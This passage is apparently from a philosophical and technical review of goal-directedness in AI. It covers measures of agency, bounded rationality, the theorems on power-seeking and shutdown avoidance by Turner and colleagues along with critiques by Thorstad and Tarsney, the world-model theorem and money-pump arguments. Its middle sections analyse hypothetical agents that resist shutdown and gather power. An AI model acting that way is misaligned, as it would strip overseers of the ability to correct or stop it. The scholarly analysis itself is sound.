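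Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* later gave the opposite kind of counterexample to the same simple definition, in which an optimiser fails to meet it. He borrowed the idea from thought experiments about moral responsibility in which someone freely does something they would have ended up doing anyway. We can make a mechanical version in which a robot tidies a room every evening while a second robot waits in a cupboard, ready to take over if the first one disappears. Removing the first robot would not make the room less tidy, so by the simple definition it is not optimising for tidiness, although it does all the tidying.

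Filan also pointed out that a person trying to make money would stop making it if their liver failed, yet the liver is hardly an optimiser for money. Flint answers that we should apply the word only to whole systems, here the person together with the economy, and not expect to find a part that does the optimising. In a later review of his post, Filan instead describes agency as "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". If he is right, a definition has to refer to how a system works internally, and not only to its results.

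### Goals that predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict a system's behaviour. We can use the laws of physics, use what the system was built to do, or treat it as an agent that acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the third method the *intentional stance*, and holds that we are justified in taking it wherever it helps us predict behaviour.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that goals are real, not just a convenient fiction, by comparing beliefs and desires to patterns in data. Suppose a picture consists of a thousand black or white dots. We could list every dot, but if they form stripes with a few stray dots, it is much shorter to describe the stripes and list the exceptions. On Dennett's view, the stripes are real because the shorter description exists, whether or not anybody has noticed it. In the same way, beliefs and desires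 are real if they let us predict people without following every neuron.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. They compare two ways of describing a system. A *device* is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An *agent* has a goal and usually chooses the best action for reaching it, with some rate of error. If we start out thinking that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

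P(agent | behaviour) = G ÷ (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents considered, and D is the same average over the devices.

They tested this on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where they could steer a triangle along any path. They compared agents, each trying to reach one of the balloons, with devices, which chose each move based on their last move and what was directly in front of them. This format allows more than 100 trillion different rules without any randomness. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were over 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon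 was hard to reach by following simple rules.

Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that a system can count as an agent by this method even if it only reacts to its inputs. For example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo includes a network that can propose good moves without searching ahead. We could describe this network with a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, or more simply as wanting to win at Go.

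The result also depends on which descriptions we allow. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent was overwhelmingly the better explanation of this path if agents could change their goals, but a device was the better explanation if each agent had to keep one goal throughout.

Admitting every possible computer program as a device does not help either. Some programs contain a planner and a goal, so they can imitate any agent. The agent description can then be shorter than the device description by at most the length of the planner's code, however much we observe. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar problem when they tried to separate goals from mistakes. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, so that a device that imitates a planner incurs a large penalty.

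### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a given goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. Suppose we want to know how far a mouse's behaviour is directed towards cheese. We first build a series of model mice with different levels of skill, from one that always gets the cheese to one that always misses it. At each level of skill the model is as random as it can be while still getting the cheese that often, so that we assume nothing else about the mouse. (Randomness of this kind is called entropy, hence the name of the measure.) We then find the model that best predicts the real mouse:

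MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>π*</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ ( log π*(d | s) − log (1/n) ) ]

U is the utility function we are testing, π is the mouse's actual policy and π* ranges over the models. The sum runs over the mouse's decisions. π*(d | s) is the model's probability of the mouse's actual choice *d* in situation *s*, and 1/n is the probability of picking that choice at random from the *n* options. E<sub>π</sub> is the average over the mouse's actual behaviour. For a single decision, a model's probability of each choice is proportional to e<sup>βU</sup>, where β represents skill and β = 0 gives random choice.

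Consider a maze with two arms. An experimenter puts cheese in one of them at random, and the mouse can smell which. It takes the arm with the cheese 90% of the time. If cheese has utility 1 and no cheese −1, the best model has β ≈ 1.1, which makes it take the cheese 90% of the time too. Using logarithms to base 2, so that the answer is in bits, we get

MEG = 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ −0.47 + 1 = 0.53

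A mouse that always found the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0. A mouse that always turned left would also score 0, because its choices do not depend on where the cheese is. Multiplying every utility by ten does not change the score, since a smaller β compensates. A mouse that avoided the cheese 90% of the time would score 0.53, the same as one that found it 90% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is also unlikely to be an accident, and they point out that such scores could be given a minus sign.

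If we do not know the goal, we can choose some variables that it might depend on and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. If we include the system's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little. If we leave out a variable that the goal does depend on, the score may be misleadingly low.

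One experiment made a goal progressively easier by enlarging the area of a grid that counted as success. The score for the best policy fell, because doing well on an easy task is weak evidence of trying. When the goal was instead inferred from the policy's behaviour, the score stayed high. The best policy always went to the nearest squares in the enlarged area, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the real goal did.

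They also proved that the measure cannot always separate ends from means. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate variable, it must score at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. For example, a system directed towards what happens next week will also appear directed towards what happens tomorrow. This helps with detecting goal-directedness early, but makes it harder to identify the system's ultimate goal.

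Another problem for the prediction claim is that the measure compares a goal only with random guessing, not with other explanations. Suppose a casino pays a prize whenever a certain coin lands heads, and the coin always does. If we treat the coin's landing as a decision and the prize as its goal, the coin scores a full bit per toss, the same as a perfect mouse. The prediction claim requires a comparison like the one Orseau and colleagues' method would make, between "it wants the prize" and "it always lands heads".

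### Whether such measures are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples are variations on a story about a mouse.

The measure does not distinguish lacking a goal from being unable to affect whether one achieves it. If there is no cheese in the maze, the mouse may be desperate for some, but every policy does equally well at getting it, so the measure gives 0. It also gives 0 if the cheese is replaced by a black hole that the mouse will fall into wherever it goes. Even if the mouse wants to reach the black hole, its behaviour cannot show this.

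It is also hard to identify a system's goal. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now, or be content to claim it and eat it later. The mouse would make the same run with any of these goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can tell them apart in general without definitions too precise to be practical.

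Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the maze. MacDermott and colleagues' measure assumes that the agent's environment does not reason about the agent. But if two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

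They argue that looking inside the system would not settle the matter either, because systems with different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They acknowledge that their choice of classifier may explain the failure, so this is weak evidence that goals leave no trace inside a network. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reveals a relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. They still see some use in such measures, but think people who use them should be open about their assumptions.

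One can accept most of this and still think goal-directedness is real. A train passenger may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground and at zero relative to the carriage, and both speeds are facts. Similarly, once we fix a class of models and their starting probabilities, it is a fact about the triangle's path that an agent model predicts it better than a device model does.

Dennett gave a related answer when the philosopher Robert Nozick raised the case of aliens who could calculate all the physical causes of our behaviour, and so would not need the intentional stance. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* explains that Dennett thought such aliens could still miss a real pattern. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phoned in an order without seeing that he could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, using quite different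 movements.

This leaves open which class of models to use, and almost anything is a pattern relative to *some* class. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system as an instance of the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program can interpret the system that way. For example, a few lines of code could translate the memory of a chess computer into positions on a board. Translating the vibrations of a rock into the same positions would require a huge table listing the whole game, so the game would come from the table rather than the rock.

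Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases also look less serious if we can change the surroundings. We can find out whether a mouse in an empty maze wants cheese by putting some in, and whether it wants cheese or just food by offering it bread. Each test rules out some goals, though never all of them, and a score from one unchanging maze would not have told us what the mouse would do in another. MacDermott and colleagues similarly note that their measure applies only to the range of situations in which someone has observed the system, and that goals that predict its behaviour equally well there may predict different behaviour elsewhere. If an AI system might cause harm, nobody could safely run some of the most informative tests outside a simulation.

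### Matters of degree

Strictly, a system is either optimal or not, but several of these definitions use a scale instead. In Flint's definition, a system can be more or less robust. Yudkowsky's measure in bits and MacDermott and colleagues' score both rise as a system achieves a given goal better or more reliably.

Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is a device rather than an agent. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, this probability was 92%. The figure means that the evidence was fairly weak, not that the triangle was 92% device and 8% agent. More evidence could have pushed the probability close to 0 or 1.

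The convergence claim is about a trend, so testing it requires a scale of goal-directedness, but the available scales don't separate goal-directedness from capability. Suppose our mouse catches a cold and finds the cheese only 60% of the time. Its score falls from 0.53 bits to 0.03, although it may want the cheese as much as ever. Likewise, a more capable AI system may score higher than its predecessor because it is better at achieving the same goals.

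## Whether results about optimal agents hold for limited ones

Many forecasts about advanced AI rest on theorems about optimal agents, which always follow the best available policy. No physical agent does this except in a very small world. Programmers have computed perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, but a game starts with 32.

Exact planning is difficult because each new fact an agent must track can double the number of possible states of the world. With 30 yes-or-no facts there are about a billion states, and a computer can plan over all of them. With 300 there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Planners can often take shortcuts, but no method of exact planning avoids this growth in every case, so computer scientists call the problem *intractable*.

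Computation also takes time and energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that a computer at room temperature must use at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules to erase one bit. A planner that erased a single bit for each of those 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states would need about 6 × 10<sup>69</sup> joules, whereas the sun will give off only about 10<sup>44</sup> joules in its lifetime. Most agents run out of time long before energy becomes the limit. A driver trying to avoid a pedestrian, for example, doesn't have a minute to work out the best way to do it.

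In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an even more ambitious ideal, an agent called AIXI that starts with no knowledge of its environment. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, discards those that have made wrong predictions, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the rest. No computer could run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to find out which of them will ever produce an output. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Even if the limit is 96 bits, just enough to store a 12-letter word, this version has to consider more than 10<sup>28</sup> programs at every step.

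### Frictionless slopes and perfect fluids

Theorems about optimal agents can be useful even though no such agents exist, just as idealised objects are useful in physics. It matters more whether the theorems' conclusions depend on the false assumption that agents are optimal.

A block sliding down a frictionless slope of 30 degrees accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared. With a friction coefficient of 0.01 the acceleration is 4.8, and with a coefficient of 0.1 it is 4.1. The philosopher Ernan McMullin called simplifications like ignoring friction *Galilean idealisations*. We can add the friction back step by step, and the less friction there is, the smaller the error from ignoring it.

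In other cases, the conclusion holds only because of the false assumption. In the eighteenth century, Jean le Rond d'Alembert proved that a ball moving steadily through a fluid with no viscosity would meet no resistance. Air has very little viscosity, but it still slows a cyclist noticeably. The drag on a fast-moving ball does not shrink towards zero as the viscosity does.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) mentions the statistician I. J. Good's proof that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Information is hardly ever free, but if it costs a penny, buying it leaves such an agent at most a penny worse off on average. Like the result about the frictionless slope, Good's theorem stays approximately true when this assumption is slightly false. It is less reliable when the agent is not a perfect maximiser, because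 a doctor with thirty seconds to decide may do worse with a patient's full 400-page file than with a one-page summary. We therefore have to test separately how relaxing each assumption affects the result.

An agent can also achieve nearly optimal expected utility without acting like an optimal agent. If resisting shutdown has an expected utility of 0.80 and accepting it has 0.79, an agent that always gets within 2% of the best expected utility may do either. So a theorem about how much expected utility optimal agents achieve may hold for real agents even when a theorem about which actions optimal agents take does not.

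### Substitutes for optimality

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people *satisfice*, or look for an option that is good enough. In one of his examples, a person selling a house sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. The seller does not have to estimate every offer that might come later, but raises the acceptable price if good offers come easily and lowers it if none come.

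In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian applied the idea of a best option to programs instead of actions. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environment. One of their examples was a machine that sorts mail. Suppose a letter arrives every second. A careful program reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes three seconds over each, so it correctly sorts about 33 letters in every 100. A cruder program takes half a second and reads 90% correctly, so it correctly sorts 90. The cruder program is better on this machine, but the careful one would be better on a machine three times as fast. The best program need not calculate expected utilities, because its designer may have done all the comparing in advance, like the programmer who filled in the chess table.

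Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply similar reasoning to people and call it *resource rationality*. On their view, many mental shortcuts make good use of limited time and attention. Someone who estimates a price may start from a number already in mind and adjust it. Each adjustment takes time and improves the estimate less than the one before, so stopping early can be sensible even though it leaves the estimate too close to the starting number. The effect of social security numbers on what people will pay, which Armstrong and Mindermann treated as a bias, might result from saving effort in this way.

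In 2013, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun gave the trade-off between utility and effort an exact form. Their agent has a default policy, which picks each option x with probability p₀(x). It moves to new probabilities p(x) that maximise

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / p₀(x) )

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its default, in units of information, and 1/β is the price of each unit. Ortega and Braun call β the *inverse temperature*, after a similar quantity in physics. The best probabilities are

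p(x) = p₀(x) e<sup>βU(x)</sup> / Σ p₀(y) e<sup>βU(y)</sup>

Suppose two options have utilities 1 and 0, the agent's default is to choose each half the time, and β = 2. The agent picks the better option with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. Its expected utility is therefore 0.88, and subtracting an information penalty of 0.16 gives a net score of 0.72. It would score 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 if it always picked the better option, and 0.5 if it kept to its default.

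As β increases, the penalty on information shrinks and the agent approaches an ordinary maximiser, so 1/β works like the friction on the slope. The same friction matters much more when the agent has more options. If one option in a million has utility 1 and the others have 0, an agent that by default chooses evenly among them and has β = 2 picks the good one only about seven times in a million.

### Whether "optimal given its limits" can be false

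These theories can be made to fit any behaviour, which is the same problem that Shah's construction raised for utility functions. Any program is bounded optimal for a machine that can run only that program. Ortega and Braun's rule fits any behaviour if we make that behaviour the default and set β to 0. We can also keep the default even and adjust the utilities. Someone who picks tea 70% of the time and coffee 30% fits the rule with β = 2 if tea has 0.42 more utility than coffee. Whenever an agent seems to fall short, a defender of the theory can add limits, such as a poor memory or a dislike of effort, until its behaviour counts as optimal.

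The claim can be refuted if the limits are specified first. An engineer who knows the speed of the letter sorter's processor can look for a better program that runs on it, and finding one would refute the claim that the current program is bounded optimal. An experimenter can estimate β from one set of choices and use it to predict another. If β is 2, the agent should pick the better option 88% of the time when the difference in utility is 1, and 98% of the time when the difference is 2. If the rate stays at 88% when the difference doubles, the rule has failed, unless the experimenter already had reason to expect β to change. This is the prediction claim again, with the agent's limits included in the description.

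We can predict what an unlimited maximiser will do from its utilities and beliefs alone, but to predict what a bounded-optimal program will do, we also need to know about the machine it runs on. This is a disadvantage, because part of the appeal of theorems about optimal agents is that they seem to apply to machines that nobody has designed yet.

### The power-seeking theorem

Omohundro's forecast that capable machines would resist shutdown and gather resources was informal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result about optimal policies.

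Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to a single end state, such as shutdown, and the other lets the agent choose among three others. The agent stays in its end state forever, so in the long run only the reward there matters. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest one (ignoring ties). An optimal agent goes to the end state with the highest reward, so it takes the second action three times in four. If that action led to 999 end states instead of three, the agent would take it 999 times in 1,000.

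The result of Turner and colleagues does not require random rewards. An agent that gets 4 for shutdown and 1, 2 and 3 for the other end states accepts shutdown. But these rewards can be shuffled among the four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 4 goes to another state, so the agent avoids shutdown. In general, for any set of rewards, if one action's set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another's, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as the second. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions make it optimal to seek power, they mean most shuffles of a given set of rewards.

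Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the average reward an optimal agent could get from there onwards, over a range of reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. In one position in the game Pac-Man, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of lasting outcomes by going another way. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real score. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

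They acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. But in the example with four end states, the result depends very little on optimality. Suppose the agent picks its end state by Ortega and Braun's rule, with an even default over all four. Before we draw the rewards, it is equally likely to choose any of the four, whatever β is, so it still takes the second action three times in four. So does an agent that always picks the *worst* end state. The argument only requires that the agent treat the end states alike apart from their rewards.

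Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a much more general version of this point. They show that, for a range of decision-makers from optimal to random, retargetability, in much the same sense as Flint's, is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. An agent that always takes the first action, whatever the rewards, is not retargetable, so the result does not apply to it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains another extension, from optimal policies to nearly optimal ones.

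Some limits remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. Suppose that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a satisficer considers shutdown first and accepts the first option with a reward above 0.5. It will shut down at least half the time, because shutdown's reward is above 0.5 half the time and the satisficer then stops without looking at the alternatives. A real machine might also need a long and difficult plan to avoid shutdown, but no plan to accept it. If planning takes a lot of time or computation, the machine may accept shutdown under many reward functions that would lead an optimal agent to resist. Whether an agent tends to avoid shutdown therefore depends on which limits it has, not only on how far it falls short of optimality.

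### Where the rewards come from

The assumption about rewards matters much more to the result than the assumption of optimality. Turner and colleagues, who include Shah, attach rewards to states rather than actions, which excludes Shah's function. They give equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards among states, although designers do not choose rewards by shuffling. They concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

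Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to connect the theorem to training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). If an agent never encounters shutdown during training, many reward functions fit its training equally well but differ over shutdown. Suppose one of them gives a one-time reward of 20 for shutting down and 1 per step for staying in some other state that the agent never visited in training. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous step's, staying there forever is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. The function with these two rewards swapped fits the training equally well, but it makes shutting down worth 1 and staying on worth 200, so the agent stays on. A swap does not always turn an agent that stays on into one that shuts down. With 5 for shutting down and 1 per step for staying on, the agent stays on both before and after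 the swap. So if all the reward functions that fit the training are equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

The main dispute is over whether they are equally likely. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour entering it. Similarly, we can divide shutdown in our example into ten states, each with a different colour of lamp showing on the machine's case. Shutting down is then optimal ten times in 13.

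Thorstad argues that either this trick would make AI systems safe, or a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, in which case we cannot predict what it will do by counting states. It seems right to reply that we should count only differences the agent is likely to care about, which excludes lamp colours. But then we need to know something about the agent's values before we can count anything.

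Thorstad also objects that we learn little about a particular agent by shuffling its values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the numbers he would be a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the proportion of shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. He thinks that a superintelligent system with imperfect but reasonable training would likewise conclude that it is better to shut down than to disempower humanity. His argument does not establish this forecast about training, nor does the number of shuffles establish the opposite one.

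Even an agent that would find power useful may not pursue it. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, a theorem about avoiding shutdown does not show that an agent would go as far as disempowering humanity to prevent being shut down.

### Power without a model of training

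Other philosophers have asked how much follows if we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers agents with randomly selected desires and finds that they tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance and that preserve their desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but points out that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

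Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he is sceptical of the argument that agents must do so to avoid exploitation. He equates more power with a wider choice of lotteries over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some improvement in every direction, an agent with random goals is almost certain to prefer it. Survival can be an example, because a surviving agent can usually get the same outcomes as a dead one by doing nothing, and it has many other options.

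But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals will choose. For example, an agent might choose between two positions when there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with utility 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. The two agents would choose different positions, so no ranking of the positions by power predicts both choices.

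The exception is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than this, whatever its goals. Absolute power is probably impossible, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because the appeal of a position changes gradually as its options change. His result is more informative about an AI system with a good chance of dominating the world than about one among many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out other things it might want. Even absolute power need not take anything away from anyone else. For example, if a group of friends will all accept any pizza topping that one of them suggests, each has absolute power over the order.

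### The world-model theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do not assume optimality at all. Their agent receives goals as instructions. A goal can have several steps and can offer alternatives. For example, someone might tell a maintenance robot either to repair a machine by a series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest alternative. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy a *regret bound*:

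P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy achieves it)

If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

A *world model* in their sense is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. Richens and colleagues prove that one can calculate such an estimate for every action and pair of states from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

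√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. For a much worse agent, with δ = 0.9, the maximum error rises to 0.22. If that agent satisfies its regret bound for goals of depth 1,001, the maximum falls to 0.07 again. An agent that usually fails at long tasks may therefore have to encode accurate information about its environment, provided its failure rate stays within the bound.

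The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's push sometimes opens a stiff door, which then closes again. We give the robot two goals to choose from. It can press button A and then have the door open at most k times in the next 100 pushes, or press button B and then have it open more than k times. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely result. If it presses B for every k up to 69 and A for every k from 70 up, we can infer that a push opens the door about 70% of the time.

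No such method works on an agent that is competent only at goals it can reach in a single step. Richens and colleagues prove that even if the agent is optimal at these goals, its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities. The theorem applies only to systems that succeed at long tasks.

The original theorem also assumes that the agent does not randomise and can observe the whole state of its environment, and that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the first two assumptions and reduces the number of goals at which the agent must be competent. For agents that randomise, δ must be below 1/2, because a robot in the door example that chose its button by tossing a coin would do at least half as well as the best policy without knowing anything about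 the door.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violated the regret bound, training them in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became competent at deeper goals. This is good evidence that the result holds approximately for agents that don't meet its assumptions, although the environment was very small.

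### Why a world model is not a goal

*World model* is an ambiguous term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from learned simulators to video generators, and notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. The theorem concerns this implicit kind. Richens and colleagues say it proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. We could recover the door's probability even from a gigantic version of the chess table that listed a good action for every goal and history, although nothing in the table predicts what the door will do.

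The result still goes further than the representation claim. As Richens and colleagues point out, a theorem like Savage's might assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random, whereas their method recovers facts about the agent's real environment. On the mechanism claim, the result shows that a competent agent must carry the information needed to predict outcomes, but not that it evaluates those outcomes or chooses on that basis.

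The theorem also doesn't show which outcomes the agent would favour. A planner works out a policy from a model and a goal, whereas Richens and colleagues work out the model from a policy and a goal, so they have to supply the goal themselves. Their agent pursues whatever goal it is given, and the theorem doesn't establish what it would do without one. The same accurate model of a building could help a robot guard its power supply or switch itself off at the end of a shift.

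## The argument that capable agents become utility maximisers

An agent with an accurate model of the world still needs some way to choose how to act. Omohundro and Yudkowsky have argued that sufficiently capable agents will all come to maximise utility, because any other way of choosing wastes things they value.

An agent is *exploitable* if it would accept every trade in some series that is certain to leave it with less of something it values and no more of anything else. The argument has three steps.

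1. An agent whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility is exploitable.
2. Sufficiently capable agents are not exploitable.
3. Therefore, sufficiently capable agents satisfy the axioms and behave as if they maximise expected utility.

Omohundro imagines someone who prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive round in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up better off, even if nobody is swindling them.

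To forecast danger from this argument, we must also assume that knowing an AI behaves as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do. Bales calls this premise *informativeness*. We cannot take it for granted, because Shah's construction fits a utility function to any behaviour.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap anything for something it prefers. It starts with A.

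| Trade | The agent now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | C | 1 cent |
| C for B | B | 2 cents |
| B for A | A | 3 cents |

Yudkowsky tells a similar story about pizza toppings in his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Like the agent that bought back its own apple, the agent in this story ends up three cents poorer and holding what it began with. Yudkowsky calls its strategy *dominated*, because another strategy (keeping the first slice) does strictly better. The story does not show which topping the agent ought to like, since an agent with any of the six possible rankings of three toppings without ties would avoid the loss.

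An obvious objection is that the agent could look ahead. Suppose it knows about all three trades, and that refusing one ends the dealing. It can see that if it held B, it would swap B for A, so accepting B means ending up with A. Since it prefers C to A, it will stop at C. The pump fails because the agent makes only the first swap, in which it pays one cent to trade A for something it prefers.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, offer a money pump that works on agents who plan ahead. For example, such a pump can exploit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The agent can buy A for one cent or continue. If it continues, it can take B for free or continue again to a free choice between C and A. At that last step it would take C, so the middle step is a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first step is therefore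 a choice between B for free and A for one cent. The agent prefers A even at that price, so it buys A, which it could have had for free by waiting.

Both pumps require a cycle of strict preferences, but transitivity can fail without one. Someone may be indifferent to one more grain of sugar in their coffee, however many grains it already contains, yet prefer no sugar to 5,000 grains. This person won't pay to swap between two cups they find equally good. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic pump therefore does not establish transitivity in full.

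### Pumps for independence and continuity

Yudkowsky builds a different money pump for agents that violate the axiom of independence, using a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning halved, so these preferences violate independence.

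Now suppose a switch has two settings, A for the certain $1 million and B for the 90% chance of $5 million. Someone will flip a coin. If it lands heads, the player gets nothing, and if it lands tails, the player gets whatever the switch is set to. Before the flip, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million, so the player pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the coin lands tails, the player now has to choose between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. Compared with leaving the switch at A, the player loses a penny if the coin lands heads and two pennies if it lands tails.

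A player who looks ahead will not pay the first penny, because they would later undo the change. But they then keep setting A even though, at that moment, they would rather have B.

Bales finds no true money pump for continuity. The nearest thing involves an agent like the person who would not risk death for a penny. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, a 1% risk or even a 0.001% risk. The agent gets something it values for its penny, so it has not suffered a sure loss, though the payment may seem excessive. Gustafsson (2022), whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* is the most thorough defence of the method, likewise claims only that his argument for this axiom is "almost" a money pump. Bales suggests that an AI built to promote wellbeing might have such preferences if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

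Bales notes that we can drop continuity and still have a formal model of an agent. But the model allows more kinds of behaviour with each axiom we drop, and it may then predict very little.

### The dispute over completeness

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that writers on AI safety had been citing nonexistent theorems to show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about exploitation. *Dutch book* arguments are, and they show that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose money whatever happens, but they restrict beliefs, not preferences. Yudkowsky's essay names Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem* as the real argument. That theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

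An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg might well not make you prefer the egg. In that case you were not indifferent, and your preferences are incomplete.

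Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. You start with A+. Someone offers you B for it, and you accept, since you do not prefer A+ to B. Then they offer you A for B, and you accept again, since you do not prefer B to A, which leaves you with the egg you started with but without the dollar.

But your preferences did not require you to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that you never take an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. After turning down A+, you would therefore refuse A and keep the album, which is not worse than A+.

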